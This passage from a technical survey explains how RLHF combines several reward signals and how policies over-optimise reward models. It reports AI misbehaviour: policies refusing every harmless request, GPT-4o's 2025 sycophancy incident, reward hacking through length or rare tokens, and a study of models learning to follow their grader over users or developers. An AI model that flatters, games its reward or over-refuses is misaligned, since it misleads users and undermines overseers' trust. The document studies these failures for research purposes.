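A company usually wants its language model to be helpful, safe, accurate and concise, but reinforcement learning needs one reward for each response because each update makes a response more or less likely by some amount. If response A is more helpful and response B is safer, separate scores for helpfulness and safety are not enough to determine which one the policy should give more often.

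A developer who updates the policy separately for each goal still has to choose how much each goal counts. In the simplest reinforcement learning methods, the update is proportional to the reward, so separate updates for helpfulness and safety add up to one update on the sum of the two rewards. A developer can also maximise helpfulness while keeping average harm below a limit. Algorithms for this usually train the policy on a single score, helpfulness minus a multiple of harm, and raise the multiple whenever average harm exceeds the limit.

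### Where the combination happens

Annotators combine several goals whenever they choose the best response overall. Written priorities can guide them, as OpenAI's did for InstructGPT, but the label does not record how they weighed the goals. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes OpenAI annotators who ranked responses to users talking about self-harm. Some preferred responses that gave a US suicide hotline number, which would not have helped users in other countries.

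A developer can instead collect separate labels for each goal and train one reward model on all of them, as Anthropic did for Constitutional AI. The balance between the goals then depends on the mix of data, sometimes in unintended ways. In an OpenAI experiment by Mu and colleagues, safety labels made up only 1% of the reward model's data, yet the first policy refused every harmless request in the test set. Only a third of the harmless prompts in the safety data came with a refusal as an example of a bad response, so refusals appeared as good responses three times as often as bad ones. The reward model scored refusals almost as highly as helpful responses. The researchers then replaced one of the weaker responses to each harmless prompt with a refusal, and the next policy no longer refused everything.

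The third option is to keep several scores and combine them with a formula. Developers can then see the balance between goals and change it without new labels, though they have to choose the formula and its weights.

### Weighted sums, gates and normalisation

The simplest formula is a weighted sum. With scores $r_1,\dots,r_n$ and weights $w_1,\dots,w_n$, the reward is

$$R = w_1r_1 + \dots + w_nr_n.$$

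Suppose response A scores 0.9 on helpfulness and 0.2 on safety, while response B scores 0.5 and 0.7. If helpfulness has weight $w$ and safety has weight $1-w$, A's reward is $0.2+0.7w$ and B's is $0.7-0.2w$. A gets the higher reward only if $w$ is above 5/9, or about 0.56.

Changing the scale of one score has the same effect as changing its weight. If the safety scores were doubled, A would score 0.4 on safety and B 1.4, and A would need a helpfulness weight above 0.71 to win. At $w=0.6$, A wins 0.62 to 0.58 on the original scale but loses 0.70 to 0.86 on the new one. Bradley–Terry scores have no fixed scale, so equal weights on separately trained reward models do not guarantee equal influence.

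A gate counts one reward only when another reaches a threshold $t$:

$$r'_{\text{help}} = \begin{cases} r_{\text{help}} & \text{if } r_{\text{safe}} \ge t,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

With a threshold of 0.5, A gets no credit for helpfulness and loses at every weight. Lowering the threshold to 0.2 lets A pass, and the result depends on the weights again.

Unlike a weighted sum, a gate depends on where each score's zero point is. Adding 5 to every safety score leaves the winner of a weighted sum unchanged but lets every response through the gate. A gate can also favour responses that fail the safety test if helpfulness scores can be negative, as centred Bradley–Terry scores often are. A response with a helpfulness score of −2 would gain 2 points by failing.

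Developers can also transform the scores before adding them together. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) uses a transformation that makes the sum behave like a logical "and", so a response needs to do well on both goals to get a high total. Logarithms of scores between 0 and 1 have this effect because the logarithm falls steeply as a score approaches 0. In the paper's experiments, the transformed sum worked better than a plain sum in both best-of-N sampling and reinforcement learning. It did so even when the policy had moved little from its starting point, where reward hacking was rare, so the "and" effect probably explains the improvement there.

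Normalisation puts scores on a common scale before the developer adds them:

$$z_k = \frac{r_k-\mu_k}{\sigma_k},$$

where $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are the mean and standard deviation of score $k$. If they come from a large fixed dataset, a small gap between two responses stays small. If they come only from the responses to one prompt, as in GRPO, it may not: with just two responses, each goal's scores become +1 and −1 however close they were.

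The table applies these rules to A and B with a weight of 0.6 on helpfulness.

| Rule | A's reward | B's reward | Helpfulness weight A needs to win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.62 | 0.58 | above 0.56 |
| Weighted sum with safety scores doubled | 0.70 | 0.86 | above 0.71 |
| Weighted sum with a gate at a safety score of 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.58 | A cannot win |
| Weighted sum of logarithms | −0.71 | −0.56 | above 0.68 |
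| Weighted sum after normalising within the pair | 0.20 | −0.20 | above 0.50 |

### Normalising each reward in GRPO

GRPO normalises rewards within each group of responses, but developers usually add the separate rewards first and normalise only the total. *Decomposer* (2026), a paper on converting music into programs, points out that the most variable reward can then dominate, whatever weights the developer intended. In one tool-use experiment, for example, the reward for correct calls ran from −3 to 3 and the reward for correct format was either 0 or 1.

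That experiment comes from *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), an NVIDIA paper whose method reverses the order. It normalises each reward within the group and then adds the results. Finally, it normalises the totals across the whole batch so that adding more rewards does not make the updates larger.

Suppose the policy writes two responses, each of which can pass or fail two tests. If the first response fails both and the second passes one, GRPO gives them −0.71 and 0.71, using the sample standard deviation. If the second passes both, GRPO gives the same values. Before the batch step, GDPO gives −0.71 and 0.71 in the first case and −1.41 and 1.41 in the second, so passing both tests has a stronger effect.

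Leaving out GRPO's division by the standard deviation also separates these two cases. But in the tool-use experiment, models trained this way matched GDPO's gains in correctness and never learned the format reliably. On mathematics problems with a limit on response length, GDPO raised accuracy on the AIME competition over GRPO by up to 6.3% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and up to 2.3% for a 4-billion-parameter model. It also kept more responses within the limit.

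GDPO does not preserve every difference between responses. If three responses score 1, 1 and 0 on one test and 0, 0 and 1 on another, their plain totals are equal, and their normalised values also cancel exactly when the tests have equal weights. GDPO can also amplify noise, as GRPO does.

Even with normalised rewards, weights may not produce the intended priorities. Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA found that when one goal was much easier than another, the policy often optimised for the easy one regardless of the weights. Giving the easy reward only after the policy had met the harder goal worked better than increasing the harder goal's weight. With this condition in place, smaller adjustments to the weights also affected the policy more predictably.

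### Llama 2's two reward models

For Llama 2, Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. It suspected that the conflict between the goals would confuse a single model, which would have to recognise hostile prompts as well as good responses. The table shows how often each model gave the higher score to the response annotators preferred, first for all pairs and then for pairs where annotators had rated one response significantly better.

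| Test set | Helpfulness model | Safety model |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, all pairs | 63.2% | 56.2% |
| Helpfulness, significantly better | 80.7% | 64.6% |
| Safety, all pairs | 62.8% | 64.5% |
| Safety, significantly better | 89.9% | 94.3% |

Each model did best on its own goal, but the helpfulness model nearly matched the safety model on safety. The safety model was much worse on helpfulness. *Llama 2* does not compare the two models with a single model trained on all the labels, so the results are consistent with Meta's explanation but don't test it.

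Meta switched between the scores instead of adding them. With both scores between 0 and 1, the rule was

$$R_c = \begin{cases} R_s & \text{if the prompt was tagged as risky or } R_s < 0.15,\\ R_h & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $R_s$ is the safety score and $R_h$ the helpfulness score. Meta then converted the result back to an unbounded scale, whitened it and subtracted the KL penalty.

Under this rule, response A beats response B by 0.9 to 0.5 on an ordinary prompt, because A's safety score of 0.2 is above the threshold. On a prompt tagged as risky, B wins by 0.7 to 0.2. If A's safety score fell to 0.14, A would lose on the ordinary prompt as well, because its reward would drop from 0.9 to 0.14.

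On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the responses that scored below 0.15 were unsafe, but the threshold caught only 55% of all unsafe responses. On prompts without a risk tag, the other 45% would have received their helpfulness scores. On tagged prompts, helpfulness did not count, so two responses with equal safety scores earned the same reward even if one was far more useful. Interconnects' *Llama 2 follow-up* identifies responses with high helpfulness and low safety, or the reverse, as the method's weak point.

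### OpenAI's rule-based rewards

In 2024, OpenAI published a method that adds a safety score to an existing reward model. The reward model learned only from comparisons of helpfulness, and the safety score came from a language model that checked each response against simple statements, which Mu and colleagues call propositions. One proposition is that the response contains a short apology, and another is that it criticises the user's request. The policy's reward is

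$$R_{\text{tot}}(x,y) = R_{\text{rm}}(x,y) + \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,\phi_i(x,y),$$

where $R_{\text{rm}}$ is the helpfulness score and each $\phi_i$ is a probability from the grading model. Most are the probability that one proposition is true. Five others combine propositions into classes, such as an ideal response or one with disallowed content.

OpenAI used a different set of features for each of three kinds of prompt: 20 features for requests the policy should refuse briefly, 23 for requests it should refuse with empathy, such as questions about methods of self-harm, and 18 for requests it should answer.

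To fit the weights, OpenAI had a language model write four responses to each of about 6,700 prompts. For a request the policy should refuse, these were an ideal refusal, two flawed refusals and a response with the forbidden content. The written policy determined their order, so people did not have to rank them. For every pair in which $y_a$ should beat $y_b$, the loss was

$$\max\big(0,\; 1 + R_{\text{tot}}(x,y_b) - R_{\text{tot}}(x,y_a)\big),$$

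which is zero once the better response leads by at least 1 point.

The fitting also adjusts for the difference in scale. Suppose the helpfulness model gives a harmful response 2.0 and an ideal refusal 0.5. The rules must favour the refusal by 2.5 points to bring the loss to zero. If the only feature is the probability of disallowed content, which is 0.95 for the harmful response and 0.02 for the refusal, its weight must be −2.69 or lower. If the helpfulness model's scores were twice as far apart, the weight would have to be −4.30 or lower.

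OpenAI also tried setting the weights by hand, from 1 for an ideal response to −1 for disallowed content, and then tried the same weights multiplied by 10. The policy produced refusals in the ideal style 2.9% of the time with the smaller weights, 67.5% with the larger ones and 76.7% with the fitted ones. With the larger weights, the policy was about as safe as one trained on human safety labels and refused fewer harmless requests, but it refused more of them than the policy trained with fitted weights.

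Researchers on the team judged responses from three policies without knowing which policy had written which.

| Reward for the policy | Responses without disallowed content | Harmless requests answered | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness model alone | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Reward model with human safety labels added | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Helpfulness model plus rules | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

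The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the first two columns, so the evaluation also combines two goals, weighted equally. A company that could not tolerate any disallowed content might still choose the policy trained on human labels. The rules' lead over the helpfulness model alone is within the margin of error here, but the difference was much clearer on 790 WildChat prompts that a moderation model had flagged as unsafe. The same moderation model found no disallowed content in 73.7% of responses from the policy trained for helpfulness alone, 95.9% from the policy trained with rules and 99.0% from the one trained with human safety labels.

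The method needed only 518 human-labelled responses, which OpenAI used to refine the grading prompts. It also needed a strong grader, as the largest model judged propositions correctly 93.6% of the time and the next largest only 74.8%. Mu and colleagues expect the method to be harder to apply to subjective tasks such as writing a good essay. For these, they suggest using the preference model to assess general quality and rules to check specific requirements.

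Later projects choose the weights in other ways. *AutoRule* (2025) adds the share of rules that a response satisfies to the reward model's score, with no fitted weights. With ten rules, each satisfied rule adds 0.1, so the rules' influence depends on how widely the reward model's scores vary. *From Constitutions to Control* fits weights to rankings, but the model being trained both ranks the responses and scores them on the criteria. The weights therefore reflect that model's preferences unless developers replace the rankings with human ones. Many of the 329 criteria describe behaviour that rarely occurred in the experiments, so there was little data for estimating their weights.

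### Different rewards for different prompts

Developers can avoid some trade-offs by using a different kind of reward for each kind of prompt. DeepSeek did this, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). It used rules to check mathematics answers and test cases to check code. A reward model judged whether free-form answers matched a known answer and scored responses to prompts with no known answer, such as requests for creative writing.

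Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes three sources of reward in its final, general stage of reinforcement learning:

- **Rules** check requirements such as following instructions or using the right format. They are precise and harder to exploit than a learned score.
- **A judge with a reference answer** scores responses to prompts that have a known answer. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, can accept a correct answer in an unexpected format, which a strict rule might reject.
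- **A scalar reward model** trained on human preferences scores responses to other prompts, with the aim of making the policy more helpful and engaging.

*ShopX* (2026), a report on a language model for online shopping, describes a similar division. A judge model scores general responses, and the developers rescale its scores to between 0 and 1. For ranking tasks, the policy gets a standard ranking score based on how closely its order matches a reference order, or zero if the output is not a valid ranking. For responses that mix text with product recommendations, the reward combines matches to the reference products with the verdict of a judge that can see their catalogue entries. Some other tasks have no reward, and for these a frozen copy of the model serves as a teacher, which keeps the policy from losing what it learned in supervised fine-tuning.

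Even with this division, developers must balance the goals, because the policy uses the same parameters for every prompt. Rewards that vary more for one kind of prompt can produce larger updates, although GRPO reduces the difference by normalising rewards within each prompt. The number of prompts of each kind then works much like a weight. In OpenAI's work on rule-based rewards, changing the ratio between requests the model should refuse and requests it should answer produced a clear trade-off between safety and unnecessary refusals. Adding more self-harm prompts improved the style of the policy's empathetic refusals without affecting the other safety measures.

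### Multi-attribute reward models

A single reward model can also produce several scores. Typically, the network learns by regression to predict ratings for attributes such as correctness and verbosity, and a weighted sum combines the predictions into one reward. *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* (2024) describes how the open model ArmoRM chooses the weights with a second network, called a gating network, which can weight the attributes differently for each prompt. The developers first train the attribute scores, then freeze them and train the gating network on preference pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss.

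Attribute ratings are expensive, so models trained on them often have much less data than ordinary reward models. In *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) averaged the scores of a weak attribute model and a stronger preference model that had been trained separately. In best-of-N sampling, the averaged score selected worse responses than the preference model's score alone.

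Their alternative trains one network with two heads. If $h(x,y)$ is the last hidden state, a preference head with weights $w_S$ produces one score and an attribute head with weights $W_M$ produces several. The loss adds the two objectives:

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(w_S^\top h(x,y_w)-w_S^\top h(x,y_l)\big)\Big] + \mathbb{E}\,\big\|W_M^\top h(x,y)-z\big\|^2,$$

where $z$ lists the attribute ratings. The preference pairs and rated responses can come from different datasets. Unlike in Apple's similar design, the attribute scores can also serve as the reward: developers can use the preference score, the average attribute score or the average of both.

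Zhang and colleagues, from Pennsylvania State University, Amazon and Harvard, presented the work at ICLR in 2026. Training the preference and attribute heads together improved both. With a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model trained on 40,000 preference pairs and NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 ratings, the preference head's RewardBench score rose from 64.2 to 71.0. With a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and the same data, the attribute head's score rose from 66.0 to 79.9 on RewardBench and from 52.0 to 64.4 on RM-Bench.

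With a gating network setting the weights, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 89.0 on RewardBench, compared with 88.8 for a 70-billion-parameter attribute model from NVIDIA. The difference is too small to show that the smaller model is better. The smaller model trained on 40,000 preference pairs in addition to the ratings both models used, so the joint design may not explain all of its score. An 8-billion-parameter version matched ArmoRM's score of 90.4 using about 20,000 rated responses, while ArmoRM used 585,400.

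Zhang and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, a high preference score guarantees a minimum average attribute score. One condition is that the preference and attribute scores are positively related overall. This assumption is reasonable for helpfulness and correctness but may fail for goals that conflict. The guarantee covers only the average, so a response could still score very low on one attribute.

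*Structural Reward Model* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) uses written notes instead of attribute scores. Five small language models, each based on Llama 3 8B, write notes on a response's meaning, background facts about the people or things it mentions, factual accuracy, style, and originality. An ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model then takes the prompt, the response and all five notes as input and produces one score. Developers can read the notes to find out why a response scored badly, but the weights on the five aspects are hidden inside the reward model, so developers cannot adjust them directly as they can with a weighted sum.

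Liu, Liang and colleagues published the method in the industry track of the language-processing conference EMNLP 2025. The notes raised a 7-billion-parameter reward model's average score on three tests from 52.0 to 63.1, and a 20-billion-parameter model's from 56.4 to 64.3. But the larger model's score on the JudgeBench knowledge questions fell from 61.7 to 59.8. Removing the fact-checking notes lowered scores by 12 to 15 points, more than removing any other kind of note.

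The team also trained policies on 1.8 million preference-labelled examples from industrial use and tested them on about 150,000 more. With GRPO, replacing an ordinary reward model with the new one raised accuracy from 82.2% to 84.4% and lowered the rate of invented facts from 13.7% to 8.2%. Results with PPO and DPO were similar.

The system with five note-writing models took 25.4 seconds to score 1,000 of the industrial examples, compared with 21.3 for the ordinary model and 106.1 for a generative reward model. The five models run in parallel, so the scoring time understates the total computation. Each also needs its own training data and design work.

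### The GPT-4o sycophancy incident

In April 2025, an OpenAI update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the problem partly to a change in the balance of rewards.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, including whether responses are correct, helpful and safe and whether users like them. One update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes meant to make better use of memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check, and that user ratings probably made the problem worse because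 they can favour agreeable responses. The company called this an early assessment and did not publish the formula or weights it uses to combine the signals.

For example, suppose the combined score is a weighted sum, and a flattering response scores 0.5 lower than a candid one on the main reward but 0.8 higher on user ratings. The candid response scores higher overall as long as the ratings have less than 62.5% of the main reward's weight. Above that, the policy learns to flatter even though the main reward has not changed. Several added rewards that each slightly favour agreeable responses could together have the same effect, even if none would alone.

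OpenAI's tests did not catch the problem. The model did well on standard evaluations, but none of the evaluations OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model. OpenAI's measures in such trials include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so the trial could favour agreeable responses, as the new reward did. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update because of the positive user results, and later called this the wrong decision.

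The release began on April 24 and reached all users the next day. On April 27, OpenAI changed the model's system prompt to reduce the sycophancy, and on April 28 it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI's first public account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

OpenAI then began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking releases over problems with personality, reliability, deception or invented facts, even when user trials looked good. It also gave more weight to hands-on testing and planned to let users opt into early trials of some updates and report problems before the full release. OpenAI had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the changes to be minor. It promised to explain future updates and their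 known limitations.

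## What happens when a model is trained to raise the score

Training against a reward model usually improves a policy's responses at first. If training goes on too long, the score keeps rising while the responses get worse, which is called *over-optimisation*. Lambert, who wrote the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes in lecture slides how the reward usually climbs and the run looks healthy, while results on other evaluations peak and then decline. By then the policy may be writing long, confident-sounding responses that are no more helpful, or repeating rare tokens that happen to raise the score.

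### How optimisation selects errors

A reward model's score reflects partly the quality of a response and partly the model's error, so choosing high-scoring responses favours both good responses and overrated ones. Suppose quality and error are independent and normally distributed around 0, with variances $V_q$ and $V_e$. The expected quality of a response that scores $s$ is then

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{quality}\mid s] = s\cdot\frac{V_q}{V_q+V_e}.$$

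If errors vary as much as quality does, a response that scores 2 has an expected quality of 1 and an expected error of 1.

This formula comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), which relates the problem to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Random error of this kind makes the score overstate quality, but expected quality still rises whenever the score does, so such error cannot explain why quality eventually falls.

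Quality falls only if the reward model's errors grow as the policy moves away from the responses the reward model was trained on. For example, a reward model that has learned to favour length keeps giving higher scores to longer responses, even when they are longer than any in its training data and the extra length no longer helps. Gao and colleagues expect errors of this kind to be the main cause of the declines they measured.

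### The gold reward model experiment

Tracking the decline with human judges would take a very large number of labels, so Gao and colleagues at OpenAI used a large reward model instead. This "gold" model was the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, and they treated its scores as true quality. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring one as preferred.

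The team trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these pairs and kept the rest for testing. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using either best-of-N sampling or PPO without a KL penalty, and scored the responses with the gold model.

They measured how far the policy had moved by $d$, the square root of its KL divergence from the initial policy. For best-of-N sampling, the divergence is $\log N - (N-1)/N$, or 5.9 for 1,000 responses and 10.0 for 60,000. Two formulas fit the gold score, with the initial policy's average set to 0:

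$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d(\alpha-\beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha-\beta\log d).$$

The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods. In both, $\alpha$ represents the gain from moving away from the initial policy, and $\beta$ how quickly over-optimisation erodes that gain. The best-of-N curve peaks at $d=\alpha/(2\beta)$ and the reinforcement learning curve at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$.

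Suppose $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.2$ for best-of-N sampling. Quality peaks at $d=2.5$, or about 1,400 sampled responses, and sampling more makes the chosen response worse. If a better reward model halved $\beta$, the peak would move to about 200 billion responses, so over-optimisation would no longer matter in practice.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data for up to 1,000 responses, then found that it held for up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula probably fails very close to the initial policy, where its slope is infinite.

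Larger proxies showed less over-optimisation. In reinforcement learning, one value of $\alpha$ fitted proxies of every size, while $\beta$ fell steadily as they grew. More data also helped, but the team found no simple formula for its effect. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Four times as much data improved the gold score substantially, but training four times on the same data did not improve it.

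Policy size mattered less than the team expected. The 6-billion-parameter policy started with better responses and gained less from optimisation than the smaller one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. The team tested only these two sizes.

Reinforcement learning moved the policy much further from its starting point than best-of-N sampling did for the same improvement, so KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing them. The two methods were more similar at equal proxy scores, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score.

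These experiments measure only the difference between the proxy and the gold model. If human annotators rate flattering responses higher, a gold model trained on their labels will also score them higher, and a policy that learns to flatter will appear to have improved.

### What later studies added

*Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reproduced the rise and fall under PPO with a different family of models, using a gold model with 6.7 billion parameters and a proxy with 1.3 billion. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same problem in methods such as DPO, which have no separate reward model. It measured quality by GPT-4's verdicts, and the reinforcement learning formula fitted the results with half the error of a quadratic curve.

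Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed a formula for the effect of data. In their simplified model, the qualities of possible responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a fraction $p$ of all responses suit any given prompt. With $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, the expected gain in quality is at most

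$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The data limit how well the policy can do, because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses and the labels contain no information about any others. On average, at most $2pM$ of the compared responses suit the prompt, and the policy can do no better than pick the best of these. The best of $m$ normal draws lies roughly $\sigma\sqrt{2\log m}$ above the average, a gap that grows very slowly with $m$.

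The formula also suggests stopping once $K$ reaches roughly $\log(pM)$, because moving the policy further brings little or no benefit and risks over-optimisation. Doubling the data raises this limit by only 0.69.

Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter NVIDIA reward model as the gold model. They trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, increasing the data by adding prompts. They then used the proxies to select from up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold score and one based on $\log M$ explained 99.0%, a difference too small to determine the exact form. Growth in proportion to $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$ explained only 57% and 80%, respectively, which rules out both.

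Returns to data therefore diminish quickly. If the gain were exactly proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, 500 times as many comparisons would raise it by about 40%. The pattern held when simulated noise changed a third of the labels. The experiments used best-of-N sampling and a reweighting of sampled responses that imitates reinforcement learning, so the formula still needs testing with trained policies and human labels.

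Gao and colleagues warned that their curves might not hold for policies capable of deliberately manipulating the reward. In July 2026, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues reported in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a project by Apollo Research and OpenAI, that reinforcement learning can teach models to follow their grader over users or developers. They took checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 without safety training and taught them that the grader rewarded one thing and users or developers wanted the opposite. Later checkpoints followed the grader more often, and a late checkpoint's honesty depended much more on whether it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty.

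### Rufus-Air, a 2026 pipeline with a scalar reward model

Amazon's *Rufus-Air*, published in September 2026, describes a current pipeline that still uses a scalar reward model. The pipeline starts from GLM-4.5-Air-Base, an open model with 106 billion parameters, and trains it in eight stages. Supervised fine-tuning comes first, followed by reinforcement learning for reasoning, coding and instruction following, then three stages of training with tools. Training against the scalar reward model comes last.

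Amazon ordered the training stages mainly by how easily a policy could exploit their rewards. Programs check the answers in the reasoning and coding stages, which leaves little room for reward hacking. The learned reward for open-ended responses is the easiest to exploit, so putting it last limits how long the policy trains under it. Later stages can still overwrite what the policy learned earlier, because every stage changes the same parameters. Amazon says this order worked but does not claim it is the best.

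The last stage was meant to fix two problems. Responses had grown longer during earlier training without becoming correspondingly more useful, and no earlier stage had checked the final response for harmful or incoherent content. Amazon used the 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 model built on Alibaba's Qwen3 and collected no new human labels.

Amazon considered prompts from three public preference datasets and first scored each dataset's existing responses with the Skywork model.

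| Dataset | Usable pairs | Average score, preferred response | Average score, rejected response | Average length in tokens, preferred / rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena Human Preference | 53,502 | 17.06 | 12.08 | 1,055 / 624 |
| HelpSteer3 | 29,506 | 9.60 | 2.95 | 439 / 373 |
| HH-RLHF | 75,815 | −4.23 | −8.41 | 79 / 73 |

Rejected responses in the Arena data score far above preferred responses in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dialogue dataset. They may well be better, since HH-RLHF dates from 2022, but the scores aren't evidence of that. Scores for different prompts have no common zero point, so only the gap within each row is informative.

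Training failed with three groups of prompts. Using all the HH-RLHF prompts, before Amazon removed examples with missing or degenerate responses, noticeably damaged coding and instruction following. With HelpSteer3 prompts, the reward rose slowly while scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse. Prompts with complex constraints or tool use were also unsuitable, because the reward model's scores did not reliably reflect whether a response had met the requirements.

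The HelpSteer3 result is surprising because this dataset had the widest gap between preferred and rejected responses. But other models wrote those responses, and Amazon found that the reward model struggled to consistently score the policy's own responses to these prompts.

Amazon trained with GRPO on the 75,815 filtered HH-RLHF prompts. It subtracted a linearly growing penalty for excessive length, but only from positive scores. Since Bradley–Terry scores have no natural zero point, this cut-off falls at an arbitrary level of quality. Preferred responses in HH-RLHF scored −4.23 on average, and a response with that score would receive no penalty however long it was. If all the responses to a prompt score below zero, the penalty gives the policy no reason to prefer a shorter one.

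The final stage raised the policy's win rate on Arena-Hard v2, a test of open-ended requests, from 83.06% to 89.05% on hard prompts and from 38.56% to 52.97% on creative writing. Scores on three other tests barely changed. Accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition fell from 85.0% to 83.75%, accuracy on AIME 2025 stayed at 90.0%, and the score on a test of instruction following rose from 80.0% to 80.7%.

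These results show that a scalar reward model can still improve a policy already trained extensively with other rewards. But Claude Sonnet 4 judged the Arena-Hard comparisons, so the gains partly reflect another model's preferences. Amazon's benchmarks also do not test harmlessness, which was one aim of the stage. On creative writing, the finished model still scored below the official version of GLM-4.5-Air (60.3%), which started from the same base model.

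### The KL penalty and early stopping

The KL penalty is the standard defence against over-optimisation, but there is little evidence that it does more than limit how far the policy moves. Gao and colleagues varied the penalty and found that the gold score depended only on the policy's KL divergence from its starting point, so the penalty had the same effect as ending training sooner. At a given divergence, it raised the proxy score but did not measurably improve the gold score. They cautioned that other PPO settings might give different results.

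In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic used a very small KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.001. The KL divergence typically stayed below 100, so the penalty typically lowered the average reward by less than 0.1. A score difference of 0.1 moves the predicted chance of winning only from 50% to 52.5%, and the researchers thought the penalty might be unnecessary.

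Early stopping needs a measure of quality other than the score the policy is trained to raise. Anthropic's researchers split their preference data in half and trained one reward model on each half. They trained policies against the first model and scored the responses with both. The two scores agreed early in training, but later the second model's scores were lower. A growing gap suggests that the policy is exploiting errors peculiar to the first model. Agreement is weaker evidence that the policy is not exploiting errors, because both models may make the same mistakes. Larger reward models were more robust in these tests.

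Amazon tracked the reward on Arena-Hard v2 prompts, which were not in the training set, during Rufus-Air's training and kept the checkpoint from iteration 29. This reward came from the same Skywork model used in training, so it could show whether gains carried over to new prompts but not whether the policy was exploiting the reward model. The separate mathematics and instruction-following tests were better for detecting damage.

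### Ensembles and weight averaging

An ensemble consists of several reward models that score the same response. Their scores should differ most on unfamiliar responses, where a single model is least reliable. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) compares three ways to combine the scores: taking the average, taking the lowest, and lowering the average according to how much the scores differ.

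Suppose three reward models give response A scores of 2.0, 1.8 and −0.5, and response B scores of 1.0, 0.9 and 1.1. A has the higher average, 1.1 to 1.0, but B has the higher minimum, 0.9 to −0.5, because one model gave A a low score for a serious fault.

All three methods almost always beat a single reward model. In best-of-N sampling, the paper found no over-optimisation with the lowest score or the disagreement penalty, but plain averaging did over-optimise when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. Under PPO, the lowest score and the disagreement penalty reduced over-optimisation but needed a small KL penalty to eliminate it. The KL penalty may therefore be more useful with an ensemble than Gao and colleagues' results for single models suggest.

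Running several large reward models takes a lot of compute. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* instead attaches three output layers to one network. This network matched the gold scores of a full ensemble of three models after one pass over the training data, while each model in the ensemble took three passes.

Weight averaged reward models (WARM) are another way to avoid the extra computation of running an ensemble. Developers train several models from the same starting checkpoint with different settings, then average their weights into one network. *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (2025) describes a version that averages six models.

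Neither method can remove an error that all the models share. In *Alignment Tampering* (2026), a weight-averaged model and two other reward models designed to resist reward hacking all scored biased responses above unbiased ones. Training with PPO increased the bias under all three, much faster with the weight-averaged model than with the other two. Best-of-N sampling also selected more biased responses as N increased. Models trained on the same labels tend to share the annotators' tastes, so ensembles are better suited to accidental errors than to systematic ones.

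### Length correction and other targeted fixes

Developers can try to remove a known flaw from the reward. Amazon's length penalty does this by adjusting the score, while another method, ODIN, changes the reward model itself. According to *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*, ODIN trains two output layers, one of which learns the preference for length. Developers discard that layer after training and use only the other as the reward.

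Correcting for length does not stop over-optimisation in general. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* tested a length correction in methods without a separate reward model. The correction changed the trade-off between KL divergence and win rate, but over-optimisation continued and may have become worse. Smaller models, and models trained to stay closer to the reference model, relied more heavily on length.

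*HARVE* (2026) edits a finished reward model without retraining it. The method first looks for directions in the network's hidden states that correspond to known kinds of reward hacking. If $w$ is the list of weights in the reward layer and $u$ is one such direction with length 1, the edited weights are

$$w' = w-(w\cdot u)\,u,$$

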